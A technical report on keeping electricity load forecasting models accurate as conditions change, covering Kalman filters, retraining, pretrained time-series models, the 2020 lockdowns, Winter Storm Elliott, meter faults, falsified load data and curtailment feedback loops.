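Suppose the estimate is 100 MW per degree, *σ* is 250 MW and the square root of *q* is 2.5 MW per degree. If every afternoon reaches 85 degrees, *x* is always 10, *P* settles at about 65.7 and the gain settles at about 0.0095. New air conditioners then raise the true response to 120 MW per degree. Ignoring noise, demand is 1,200 MW above the base, so the forecast of 1,000 MW above the base is 200 MW too low. The new estimate is 100 + 0.0095 × 200 = 101.9 MW per degree, which raises the next forecast by 19 MW.

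The speed depends on the ratio of *q* to *σ*². The table keeps *σ* at 250 MW and varies *q*.

| Assumed daily change in *θ* (standard deviation) | Share of each error corrected the next day | Days to correct half of a lasting change | Effect of one 500 MW meter error on the next forecast | Standard deviation of forecast errors if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 MW per degree | 1% | 70 | 5 MW | 251 MW |
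| 2.5 MW per degree | 9.5% | 7 | 48 MW | 256 MW |
| 25 MW per degree | 62% | 1 | 309 MW | 301 MW |

The fastest setting adapts within a day, but it also responds to noise, so forecasts in quiet periods are about 20% less accurate than with a fixed, correct coefficient.

A filter can also adjust the wrong coefficient. If the extra 200 MW came from a data centre rather than air conditioners, this filter would still raise *θ* towards 120, because *θ* is the only coefficient it can adjust. Forecasts would be right at 85 degrees, 200 MW too low at 75 and 200 MW too high at 95. A second coefficient for the base load would help, but as long as every afternoon reaches 85 degrees, a change in either coefficient would fit the data equally well.

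Obst and colleagues chose the variances that best explained the training data. The coefficients therefore adapt at a speed suited to ordinary years, which is probably too slow for a crisis. Engineers can raise the variance once, on a date they specify, so that the coefficients can jump. VIKING, a method that de Vilmarest and Goude used later, estimates the variances along with the coefficients, so it can adapt faster without anyone specifying a date.

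### Neural networks that keep learning

Online learning updates a neural network as data arrive, usually by changing all its weights. After a new measurement, software calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The step size controls how fast the model adapts, much like the gain in a Kalman filter, but ordinary online learning does not estimate how uncertain each weight is.

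Miao, Yang and Cai (2026), in *AdaptLSTM*, tested two schedules for updating a neural network on forecasts for 301 cloud servers, whose recorded load they multiplied by 1.5 halfway through the test. Updating the network at every time step lowered the mean absolute error by 7.6%. Updating it only after an alarm, 42 times in 301 steps, lowered the error by 5.3%. They took a single gradient step per update because several steps on the same data made the network overfit.

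Updating a model in small steps can be too slow when load patterns change. Jagait, Fekri and colleagues (2021), in *Load Forecasting Under Concept Drift*, found that a neural network updated online for household load did not respond rapidly to drift, so they combined it with a simple time-series model that they refitted on recent data. For four homes, the combination had a lower overall error than either model alone.

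Larger update steps can fit a model too closely to a few unusual days. Salihoglu, Ahmed and Asadi (2025), in *Adaptive Online Learning with LSTM Networks for Energy Price Prediction*, therefore update a copy of the network and keep it only if its error on a separate validation set falls by enough. On Californian electricity prices, this lowered the mean absolute error by 3.4% and the mean squared error by 23% compared with a fixed network, so most of the gain probably came from avoiding very large errors. Validation data from before the drift would cause the method to reject necessary updates.

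Forecasting models are hardest to adapt during extreme weather. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, a 2026 paper on forecasting with very few examples, warns that online methods can be unreliable in these conditions because informative data are scarce, measurements may arrive late, and rapid updates can be unstable.

Neural networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what the network learned from old data. This happens because the network uses the same weights to forecast under many conditions. Suppose one unit outputs 1 on a mild day and 3 on a freezing day, and its output is multiplied by a weight of 400 MW. It adds 400 MW to the mild-day forecast and 1,200 MW to the freezing-day forecast, and both forecasts are right. In spring, demand on mild days falls by 50 MW, and online learning lowers the weight to 350 MW. This corrects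 the mild-day forecast but also lowers the freezing-day forecast by 150 MW, although demand on freezing days hasn't changed.

One remedy is rehearsal, in which the software stores old examples and mixes some of them into every update. The error on a stored freezing day would rise as soon as the weight fell, so training would favour a change that suits both freezing and mild days, perhaps in a unit that is active only in mild weather. Miao and colleagues mention rehearsal but don't use it, because they aim to stay accurate on the current workload. A grid operator, however, will need the winter response again within months.

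Stored examples also go out of date. If the network is retrained on a freezing day from before the heat pumps were installed, it learns the old demand, so engineers would have to add an estimate of the heat pumps' consumption to that day's data. Another option is to keep most of the network fixed. De Vilmarest and Goude used a Kalman filter to update only the last layer of their network. This preserves the patterns learned by the earlier layers, but a change in the last layer can still alter the forecast for a freezing day.

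### Fitting the whole model again

Full retraining can change every parameter and, if engineers wish, the inputs and the type of model. How quickly the forecasts adjust to a change depends mainly on how much of the training data comes from after it. For example, 30 days after new data centres add 100 MW of load, only 8% of the data in a one-year sliding window includes that load. If the model has no input that distinguishes old data from new, retraining will correct only about 8 MW of the 100 MW error. With a 90-day window, it would correct about 33 MW.

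Engineers can instead keep all the data and give older days less weight. If the weight halves every 30 days, the new model corrects about 50 MW of error after a month, but a day in January counts only 1.5% as much as a day in July. If the weight halves every year, the January day counts 71% as much, but the model corrects only about 6 MW after a month. A short window or half-life therefore loses evidence about rare weather, while a long one makes the model slow to adjust to drift.

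Adding an input can avoid this trade-off. If engineers know when the data centres opened, they can include the sites' capacity or a flag for the opening date. They can then use ten years of weather data and still estimate the new load from the past month.

### The lockdowns of 2020

The pandemic tested most of these methods on the same sudden change. After France began its lockdown on 17 March 2020, demand fell and the daily pattern on working days came to resemble a Saturday's. The error of French additive models rose from its usual level of about 1% to about 5% in the first weeks, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

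Obst and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 2012 to August 2019, with a separate version for each half-hour of the day. They then compared ways of adapting it. The table gives the average percentage error before the lockdown, in its first month, and after that month until early June.

| Method | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
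| Fixed additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| With a correction for recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Kalman filter, *q* = 0 | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, *q* from past data | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same filter with a jump on 16 March | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Blend, including a Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

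The filter with *q* = 0 barely adapted because, after more than seven years of data, the estimated uncertainty in its coefficients was close to zero. Allowing one large jump at the start of the lockdown reduced the first month's error by about a quarter compared with the filter at its normal adaptation speed. Fine-tuning, which starts from the old parameters and usually takes 50 to 100 gradient steps on the lockdown data, did nearly as well.

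All these methods need some French data from after the change. To adapt the model from the first day, Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They fine-tuned an Italian model, measured how its coefficients had changed, scaled those changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model. Over the first two days, the adapted model's root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the fixed model and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with the jump. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the Italian changes had made the French forecast's error about twice the fixed model's.

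The blend's Saturday model treated every day as a Saturday. It performed poorly alone, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but its forecasts were too low when those of most other models were too high. Including it reduced the blend's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. In the second period, it made the blend slightly worse.

The best results relied on people who knew about the lockdown to choose the date of the jump and add a Saturday model. Without such help, the Kalman filter removed about a third of the extra error in the first month. Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures, so their figures exclude weather forecast errors.

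A forecasting competition then tested adaptation almost a year into the pandemic. From 18 January to 16 February 2021, entrants forecast hourly load 16 to 40 hours ahead for the undisclosed place described earlier. The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, trained their original models on data up to January 2020. The table shows the mean absolute error in megawatts for four kinds of model, all with the correction for recent errors.

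| Change to the coefficients | Linear | Additive | Neural network | Past load only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| Kalman filter, *q* = 0, one jump in March 2020 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 27.9 |
| Kalman filter, *q* from data before 2020 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| Kalman filter, larger *q* from 2020 data | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| VIKING | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 | 14.4 |

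Adaptation halved the linear model's error, but with the wrong filter settings it more than doubled the neural network's. A filter with *q* = 0 and a single jump had worked well in France, where the test began on the day of the jump. Ten months later, the coefficients had probably settled on an average of conditions since March and could no longer change quickly.

Retraining a random forest every day on all available data gave an error of 15.0 MW, higher than the linear, additive and neural network models with a well-tuned filter. The random forest had also been less accurate than those models before the pandemic, so the difference can't be attributed to the adaptation method alone. A blend of 28 models had the lowest error, at 10.9 MW.

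De Vilmarest and Goude kept changing the blend in response to the latest results, at one point relying on a single model that had done well the week before. Their final error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept the first version. They later discovered that a bug had set the forecasts of two of their random forests to zero. The correction for recent errors had turned these zeros into forecasts based on past load, which probably made the bug harder to notice.

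### The French savings of 2022

In the autumn of 2022, gas was scarce, many French nuclear plants were out of service and the government asked people to save energy. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023) estimates that demand from 10 October to 1 March was 10.6% below what the temperature and calendar would have implied in 2014–18. The French transmission operator put the fall at 9%. The change took about five weeks to develop and, unlike the one during the first lockdown, lasted for months.

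From September 2022 to February 2023, a fixed additive model had an average error of 3.5%. A Kalman filter with *q* = 0 reduced this to 3.1%, one with a positive *q* to 1.9%, and a blend to 1.8%. Doumèche and colleagues then added an estimate, from mobile phone data, of how many people were at work. This lowered the fixed model's error only to 3.3%, but it also improved the adaptive models, and the blend's error fell to 1.6%. The phone data would take a few days to prepare, so a grid operator would gain somewhat less.

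*Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023), a study of regional net load in Great Britain, suggests that adaptation can partly replace missing inputs. Removing two hard-to-obtain inputs harmed the adaptive model less than the fixed one. The range of outcomes predicted by a Kalman filter was not always reliable, so the study used a second adaptive method to correct it.

### Pretrained models

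A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained once on a very large collection of data from many fields. In zero-shot forecasting, a user supplies the recent history of a new series, called the context, and the network forecasts the series without any change to its weights. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a paper on cloud computing, argues that such a model has no fitted parameters to become stale and therefore needs no retraining trigger.

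*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models with conventional ones on 54 energy data sets, including national and household demand, wind and solar output, and prices. The forecasts covered one to three days. The table gives the median root mean squared error as a share of the average size of the series.

| Model | All data | Load data |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 0.472 | 0.038 |
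| TiRex-2, zero-shot | 0.474 | 0.058 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 0.611 | 0.063 |
| Random forest | 0.696 | 0.108 |
| Chronos-2 after fine-tuning | 0.599 | 0.140 |

The two zero-shot models in the table used weather forecasts and the calendar as well as past values. They beat XGBoost and random forests trained on the full history of each series. About 2,000 readings of context, or three weeks of data at 15-minute intervals, were usually enough.

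Fine-tuning produced the best forecast more often than any other method, but it also failed badly on some series. Obermeier and colleagues suggest forgetting or overfitting as possible causes. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) had better results in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*. When future temperatures and wind and solar output were known perfectly, fine-tuning Chronos-2 on several years of data with a very small step size lowered its day-ahead error for California from 2.47% to 2.13%. According to *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Time Series Foundation Models for Electrical Load Forecasting* (2026), how much adaptation these models need is still an open question. The paper tests methods such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

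In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) call the wider evidence mixed. They cite studies in which simple linear models beat many transformers, the type of network behind many pretrained models. Those studies used data with strong seasonal patterns, which electricity load also has. In other studies they cite, transformers beat even well-tuned conventional models on manufacturing and economic data.

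Even the FETS results don't establish that a grid operator can stop adapting its models. The main test period was only about seven weeks for data at 15-minute intervals, and the conventional models were not updated during it. Obermeier and colleagues say they did not systematically test whether pretrained models avoid the need for retraining. They also did not compare these models with a Kalman filter or a grid operator's own forecast.

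Pretrained models can respond to a change in the data without waiting to be refitted. If a data centre opens, its load enters the context with the next meter reading, and after three weeks a three-week context contains only readings from after the opening. But a short context has the same weakness as a short training window. Three weeks of April data contain no heatwave, so the model has to infer how demand responds to 100°F from mild days and from what it learned from other series. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 readings, which is 85 days at 15-minute intervals or 341 days of hourly data, but even that wouldn't include a cold spell from three years ago.

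When a pretrained model reads recent data as context, a faulty meter can affect the very next forecast. Retraining gives engineers a chance to find the fault before the new version goes live, whereas a pretrained model adapts without producing a new version to inspect. The damage is easier to undo, however, because correcting the readings in the context completely removes the fault's effect on later forecasts.

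Accuracy also depends on the other inputs. When Kaljevic and colleagues added heavy noise to the future inputs for New England, Chronos-2's error rose from 1.9% to 9.1%; with fine-tuning, the error under noise was 7.3%. The error of a smaller network they trained on local data reached only 5.2%. A grid operator would therefore still have to monitor the weather forecasts it uses.

Pretrained models also change when their developers release new versions. Because the forecasts share a model, an upgrade affects all of them at once. Obermeier and colleagues tested only models with openly available weights. A grid operator can store and run these models itself, so it can keep using the old version until it has compared the two on its own data.

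## How retraining can make a model worse without an alarm

A retrained model can pass every check and still leave control-room operators worse off than before. Silent degradation is a loss of operational usefulness that the system's own monitoring does not report. When the cause is a new release, two conditions hold:

- In the conditions that lie ahead, the candidate causes more operational harm than the incumbent would have. In the invented region, harm could mean the number of hours in which demand exceeds the forecast by more than the 600 MW reserve.
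- Every quantity that the software monitors, such as the average error or the sum in a drift detector, stays within its limits.

A forecast that is 9,000 MW too low during a winter storm does not meet the second condition, because everyone in the control room notices it within hours.

Other fields have the same problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes AI training runs in which the system gets worse while monitoring shows normal operation, in one case because of a bug in a widely used open-source library. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), a paper on sorting documents, warns that automatic retraining can raise average accuracy while lowering it for an important class of documents, and that nobody notices the drop until a critical document goes to the wrong place.

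Automatic retraining assumes, among other things, that recent data resemble future conditions and that the records are correct. If either assumption is wrong, retraining can make a grid forecasting model worse without setting off an alarm.

### When rare weather leaves the training window

If severe cold spells reach the invented region independently of one another, once every five years on average, the chance that a training window contains none is 82% for a one-year window, 55% for three years and 14% for ten. A 90-day window that ends on 30 November contains no winter days.

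Demand in the region rises by 60 MW for each degree the temperature falls between 50°F and 20°F. Below 20°F it rises by 90 MW per degree, because heat pumps switch on electric heating elements. The incumbent's training data include a spell at 0°F, so it forecasts such days well. Then the software retrains on a three-year window that no longer includes that spell, and the coldest day in the window is at 20°F. If the candidate is a linear model, it continues the slope of 60 MW per degree, and its forecast for a 0°F day is 600 MW too low, which uses up the whole reserve. If it is a decision tree, it cannot extrapolate, and its forecast is 1,800 MW too low.

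The two models give the same forecast on every day above 20°F. If the candidate has also learned about a new data centre, its average error is lower and it replaces the incumbent. Detectors that rely on forecast errors can't find the problem before the next cold spell. A range check on the inputs would give a warning, but only a day or so ahead.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews similar evidence from hospitals. In one study of patient records, repeated updates could increase false positives even while the model's main score looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. Hospital patients are a poor analogy for regional load, but this advantage probably carries over because a longer history contains more rare cases.

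### Winter Storm Elliott

Load models can make large errors in weather that is missing from their training data, as PJM's did during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), the models were trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022. PJM's peak load forecast was 6.6% too low for 23 December (126,968 MW against an actual 136,010 MW) and 7.2% too low for 24 December (121,723 MW against 131,113 MW).

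PJM attributes the error to extreme weather coinciding with the holiday. The cold was outside the range of the training data, and the temperature drop was the steepest in at least ten years. Christmas Eve fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016. The lowest load on 24 December was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years.

This error came from extrapolation rather than retraining. PJM does not attribute it to a newly released model. Its staff also looked for a shift to electric heating that would have made the models out of date, but found none large enough to explain the error. A ten-year training window would have added the polar vortex of 2014, but no day that combined a holiday with such a fast drop in temperature.

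The storm does show how recent data can mislead people as well as software. On 22 December, PJM's staff had raised the next day's peak forecast from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW, which made it more accurate. While they were preparing the forecast for 24 December, load was running below the forecast, and they concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would keep doing so. They lowered the preliminary peak forecast by about 2,300 MW, and load then rose far above the new figure. An automatic correction for recent errors could have made the same mistake. But the staff's reasoning does not explain most of the error. Sotkiewicz shows that at 5:45 a.m. on 23 December, PJM's forecast for 8 a.m. the next day was already 8.62% too low.

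Unavailable generation was a bigger problem for PJM than the load forecast. PJM began 23 December with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity, but by the next morning's peak about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable. PJM got through the storm without disconnecting customers.

The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, had a peak forecast error of 9% in the same storm. A spokesperson told S&P Global that there was too little historical data on extreme wind chill to determine its effect on load. The models may also have lowered their forecasts to account for snow and ice that never came.

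Adding a storm to the training data does not guarantee a good forecast for the next one. In late January 2026, PJM's forecasts were too high. The Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026) reports that the company's review found the weather was warmer than expected and that closed schools and offices had reduced demand. If PJM was still using a three-year training window, Elliott had dropped out of it by then.

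### When the record shows less than customers wanted

The second premise is that the records are correct. A forecast is supposed to predict how much electricity customers will want, but meters record only how much they receive. The two differ most when the grid operator has to disconnect customers.

In February 2021, ERCOT ordered network companies in Texas to disconnect up to 20,000 MW of load during a severe cold spell. The orders lasted 70.5 hours. ERCOT estimated that the peak would have reached 76,800 MW without the disconnections (S&P Global, 2021). In the raw data, some extremely cold hours therefore look like hours of moderate demand. A model trained on them will forecast too little load for the next extreme cold, and the training data contain few other hours that cold to correct it.

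ERCOT published a series of estimated load without the disconnections. Engineers can make such an estimate in two ways, and both have weaknesses:

- **Adding the disconnected load to the measured load.** Network companies may disconnect more or less than the grid operator ordered. Some customers who still have power also cut their use because of the price, which stayed at or near $9,000 per megawatt-hour for most of the emergency. Homes that regain power draw more than usual for a while, because all their heaters run at once.
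- **Rerunning the load model with the actual weather.** In unprecedented cold the model has to extrapolate. If engineers then put its output into the training data, the next model learns the old model's guess as if it were a measurement.

Leaving out the affected hours avoids both problems, but it also removes the examples of rare cold that the model most needs. The best data are probably from the hours just before the disconnections began, when it was already very cold and everyone still had power.

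Demand response causes a smaller version of the same error. Customers in these programmes agree to cut their use when the grid operator asks, and unless someone adds the cut back, the record shows low demand on exactly the days when demand was highest. PJM did add it back to its Elliott peaks. The amount matters, however. On 23 December PJM expected the programmes to cut load by 4,336 MW, but customer data later showed a cut of only about 1,100 MW. Adding back the expected figure would have made the recorded peak more than 3,200 MW too high. PJM also asked the public to save energy from 04:00 on 24 December, and no meter can show how much higher load would have been without that appeal. (When the forecast itself prompts such cuts, a further problem arises, which the next section covers.)

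Meter faults are less dramatic but much more common. A meter that gets stuck at 4 a.m. keeps recording night-time demand all day. Missing readings lower the total if software only adds up the readings it receives. If 2% of a day's readings are missing at random, a 50 MW substation appears to draw 49 MW. If the same gaps all fall within three evening hours, 16% of those hours' readings are missing, and recorded load is 8 MW too low when the network is busiest. This is a realistic worry, because *Large-Scale Evaluation of Advanced Imputation Methods for Missing Values* (2026) found that gaps in smart meter data cluster at particular times of day and are most frequent in May and November.

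Broken customer meters have less effect on data for a region's total load, because grid operators often calculate it from power plant output and flows to neighbouring grids. Local forecasting models lack this protection, and they are the models a company is most likely to retrain automatically.

### Experiments with faulty and falsified data

*Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (Liang, 2026) is the most direct test of meter faults. Liang inserted faults into hourly electricity readings from 12 US buildings in 2016, trained models on them and forecast load 24 hours ahead from April to December 2017. The faults included missing, negative and extremely high values, and eight-hour stretches of zeros, of one repeated value or of readings 100 times too high. The table gives the mean absolute error relative to a simple rule that repeats an earlier week's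 load, so a value of 1 means the model is about as good as the rule.

| Training data | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inserted faults | 0.760 | 0.741 | 0.812 |
| Faults in 0.10% of rows | 1.415 | 1.040 | 1.192 |
| Faults in 1.6% of rows | 4.545 | 3.393 | 2.843 |
| Faults in 1.6% of rows, then repaired | 0.729 | 0.711 | 0.806 |

Faults in one row in a thousand raised the error of gradient boosting by 86%. One model served all 12 buildings, so a fault in one building's data distorted the forecasts for others. Liang chose the 1.6% fault level to match published studies of real meters, in which the share of missing readings alone ranged from 0.03% in an Irish trial to 17.2% in a British panel.

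The repair software filled gaps of up to three hours with the last valid reading. It filled longer gaps, up to 48 hours, with the median for the same weekday and hour over the previous eight weeks. The median worked well for ordinary days, but in a cold snap it would replace extreme demand with typical demand.

The experiment probably overstates the damage from faults that are hard to notice, because Liang attributes the harm mainly to readings 100 times too high and to blocks of zeros, which are easy to notice. The software found all of the missing readings, negative readings and readings 100 times too high, but only 68% of the stuck readings. Some meters naturally repeat the same value for hours, so a frozen meter can look normal.

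Liang's first version of the cleaning software raised the forecast error by 25% compared with no cleaning. It removed 22,033 rows, of which only 19 contained inserted faults. One building lost 97.9% of its training year because its meter recorded in coarse steps, and others lost nights and weekends when they really were idle. Liang could measure this harm because the test data contained no inserted faults and had not been cleaned. If a grid operator had cleaned its test data the same way, it would have removed many of the hours that revealed the mistake.

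Other researchers have studied deliberate falsification. Luo, Hong and Fang published an early benchmark in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (2018). For *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (2022), Luo, Hong and colleagues altered two years of hourly loads from a forecasting competition and then forecast the third year. The table gives the average percentage error.

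| Change to the training data | Ordinary regression | Absolute-error regression | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.22% | 5.33% | 5.38% |
| 40% of loads cut by 10% | 6.97% | 6.64% | 6.37% |
| 40% of loads cut by 30% | 13.36% | 7.63% | 6.17% |
| 40% of loads cut by 60% | 24.59% | 8.15% | 6.23% |
| All loads altered, by +15% on average | 12.80% | 12.63% | 11.31% |

Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so large false values can shift the fit a lot. Absolute-error regression is less affected by them. The weighted method first fits an absolute-error regression and then gives each hour the weight e^(−*u*), where *u* is the distance between that hour's fitting error and the median fitting error, divided by the typical distance. An hour at the typical distance gets a weight of 0.37, and an hour at five times that distance gets 0.007.

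These defences work against large changes to some of the data. They fail when every reading is slightly wrong, because no reading stands out. When Luo and colleagues altered all loads by an average of +2.5%, the error of ordinary regression fell from 5.22% to 5.09%, presumably because the original model's forecasts were somewhat too low. Luo and colleagues did not test a bias that grows slowly, which matters most for repeated retraining.

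Like bad records, demand readings from a genuine cold spell can lie far from the fitted curve, so the weighted method may give those hours almost no weight. Protecting the model against bad records can therefore make it worse in rare weather.

Another defence is to find the false readings before training, which Yue, Hong and Wang (2019) aimed to do in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*. Hong calls data quality a big challenge in practice that academic work underestimates. Detection also has limits. *Data Poisoning* (2024) cites a study in which false loads, false temperatures and a combination of the two all harmed load forecasts even with detectors in place.

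### Why the score improves as the forecast gets worse

If the meters record 100 MW too little, a model that forecasts true demand correctly will seem to forecast 100 MW too much, while a model that has learned the fault will seem unbiased. A release check that uses the same records will therefore rate the faulty model as more accurate.

Retraining can make a model worse gradually. Suppose the invented region calculates its load by adding up substation meter readings, and some meters stop recording a total of 100 MW of load. The software retrains the model every month on the past year of data. After one month, a twelfth of the training data is faulty, so the new model's forecasts are about 8 MW lower. Each later release lowers them by about another 8 MW, until all the training data is faulty.

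| Months after the fault | Mean absolute error in the faulty records | Mean absolute error against true demand | Hours a year in which demand exceeds forecast plus reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 216 MW | 200 MW | 73 |
| 3 | 209 MW | 201 MW | 96 |
| 6 | 204 MW | 204 MW | 124 |
| 9 | 201 MW | 209 MW | 159 |
| 12 | 200 MW | 216 MW | 200 |

The monthly score improves all year while the forecast gets worse. No single release changes the forecast by more than about 8 MW, which is far too little for a control-room operator to notice.

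The drift detector that engineers set up earlier, a CUSUM on signed errors with an allowance of 50 MW, would first go off on day five, because forecasts suddenly seem 100 MW too high. If the alarm leads only to retraining, the apparent bias shrinks with each new model, so the alarm comes later each month and stops after half a year. To anyone watching the detector, retraining would seem to have solved the problem.

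A measurement that does not depend on the broken meters, such as power plant output, would expose the fault. The plants would be producing 100 MW more than the recorded load and normal losses could explain. Control-room operators might also notice that they keep needing more generation than forecast, but an average shortfall of 100 MW is hard to see among hourly errors of 200 MW.

Checking the inputs before training can catch some faults, but not all. Sadeghian and colleagues define "subtle corruption" as faults that pass the data filter, such as a change of units in only part of the data or a number of missing values just below the limit. These faults delay the drift detector and then spoil the retrained model. One of their checks measures how much each input changes on average between readings and compares this with clean data. It should catch a frozen meter even if it froze at a plausible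 value. It would miss a meter that consistently reads 10% too low, since the changes between readings shrink by only 10%.

### Detectors that start again after each retraining

A new model has no error history, so a drift detector such as Page-Hinkley may have to restart and build its baseline from the new model's errors. In the software that Sadeghian and colleagues describe, the detector also resets when a new model fails and the old one returns to service.

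The drift detector needs some kind of reset after retraining, because otherwise the old model's errors could set off an alarm about the new one. But the reset can make the new model's error the normal level, however high it is.

To see how losses could build up, suppose each monthly retraining of the model in the invented region raises the mean absolute error by 15 MW, and this time the records are correct. If engineers keep 200 MW as the reference error in the CUSUM of daily errors, the second retrained model, with an error of 230 MW, sets off the alarm on its 21st day in service.

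If the software instead takes the reference from each new model's first days in service, the later errors match the reference and the sum stays near zero. After 12 retrainings, the mean absolute error is 380 MW. If the errors still follow a bell curve with no bias, demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve in about 910 hours a year, up from 73. A release check that compares each candidate only with its predecessor and allows a rise of 20 MW would approve all 12 models.

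Losses this large and regular are unlikely, and anyone who compared this July's error with last July's would see them. Smaller losses are easier to miss, because a difference of 20 or 30 MW between two Julys could also come from the weather. A fixed reference error avoids the problem, but engineers still have to change it with the seasons and when the grid becomes harder to forecast, and each time they may accept a worse model as normal.

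### Documented cases

Neither Winter Storm Elliott nor the Texas emergency of 2021 is a known case of a retrained model harming a grid forecast. A change PJM made to its holiday forecasting before Elliott comes somewhat closer. Its winter holiday forecasts had more often been too high than too low in the preceding years, and PJM had changed its procedures to correct this. Such a correction would have increased the error during Elliott, when load was 9,000 MW above the forecast. But PJM mentions the change only as background, and does not list it among the main causes or estimate its effect.

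The reserve shortfall that ERCOT disclosed in July 2026 is a clearer example of a change that did harm while forecast accuracy looked normal. Part of the cause was a mistake in how a new reserve model processed past forecast errors. Monitoring forecast error could not have revealed this mistake because it was not in the forecasts themselves. However, the mistake did not involve automatic retraining.

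Published accuracy figures are unlikely to reveal silent degradation. To prove that an update did harm, an investigator would need the release date, the old and new models' forecasts for the same hours, and corrected load data. A monthly average provides none of these, and it is wrong if the load records are wrong. A lack of published cases could therefore mean that bad releases are rare or that nobody has recognised them, so it cannot show whether the chance of a bad release is below the 0.7% at which monthly retraining breaks even in the invented region.

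## When the forecast changes the load it predicts

The third premise of automatic retraining is that the forecast did not alter the records. This can be false even if every meter works perfectly. If people lower the load in response to a forecast of high load, the forecast has changed the data used to train its successor. Such feedback loops are hard to avoid when a forecast is meant to prevent what it predicts. The EU's AI Act has a rule on them.

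### Shaving the peak in the Netherlands

Alliander runs the distribution network in about a third of the Netherlands, and parts of it are full. The company forecasts congestion at thousands of grid locations with the open-source program OpenSTEF, according to LF Energy's *OpenSTEF*. If the forecast load exceeds what a cable or transformer can carry, Alliander curtails by having flexible customers use less power or wind and solar parks produce less. These requests have to go out a day ahead, according to van Es (2024) in *Net Congestion Forecasting*, so Alliander must act on the forecast before it can see the load. After curtailment, the realized load has no peak, according to Ruiter (2024) in *OpenSTEF*.

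A correct forecast of an overload therefore looks like a false alarm afterwards. According to LF Energy (2024), Alliander considers continuous retraining necessary because the grid keeps changing. Each retraining could then train the next model on data that lacks the predicted peaks.

Kok and colleagues, one of whom works at Alliander, warn about this. Unless engineers correct the training data for curtailment, loads above the limit may vanish from it. Some types of model may then stop forecasting overloads until real ones start to damage equipment. OpenSTEF's *Common Use Cases* recommends XGBoost for congestion, which normally uses decision trees and so can hardly extrapolate to loads above those in the training data. The guide also suggests giving peak periods extra weight in training. This is sensible when the data is clean, but a curtailed peak could lose the extra weight because it no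 longer looks like a peak.

OpenSTEF's public guides describe no step for correcting curtailed load. Its *Intro to Energy Forecasting* stresses data quality in general and includes a chart of a solar park near Rotterdam that switches between full output and zero several times a day despite the sunshine. Its *Liander 2024 Short Term Energy Forecasting Benchmark* gives researchers a year of measurements from 55 Dutch grid points, with weather, prices and typical consumption profiles but no record of interventions. Anyone who trains a model on it has to guess which low readings were caused by interventions. Alliander may well correct its own data internally, and no one has published a case of this loop causing an overload there.

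### A line with a limit of 100 MW

In a simple example of this loop, a line can carry 100 MW, but its load would peak at 110 MW every day without intervention. The grid operator curtails load by the amount the forecast exceeds the limit, and customers deliver the full reduction. The model forecasts the average of the last two measured peaks, which were both 110 MW at the start.

| Day | Forecast (MW) | Curtailed (MW) | Measured peak (MW) | Recorded error (MW) | Overload (MW) |
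|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 100 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 105 | 5 | 105 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 2.5 | 107.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 106.25 | 6.25 | 103.75 | −2.5 | 3.75 |
| Eventually | 105 | 5 | 105 | 0 | 5 |

On day 1 the forecast is right and the line stays within its limit, but the recorded error is the largest of any day. If the forecast is *F*, the measured peak is 110 − (*F* − 100), or 210 − *F*. The forecasts settle at 105 MW, the only value at which the forecast and the measured peak are equal. From then on the recorded error is zero, but the line is overloaded by 5 MW every day.

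A drift detector that uses forecast errors would detect no problem, but the line's meter reads 105 MW on a line built for 100. The overload would go unnoticed only if nobody compared measured load with the limit. That comparison is easy in this example because every day is the same. On a real line, where peaks vary with the weather, engineers could mistake regular small overloads for ordinary forecast error.

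The usual comparison between models also favors the wrong one. Suppose an engineer notices the problem and builds a candidate model that forecasts 110 MW. On recent records, the candidate's forecast is 5 MW too high and the incumbent's has no error. If the candidate goes into service anyway, the operator curtails 10 MW and the meters record 100 MW. This ends the overload, but the candidate's measured error doubles to 10 MW.

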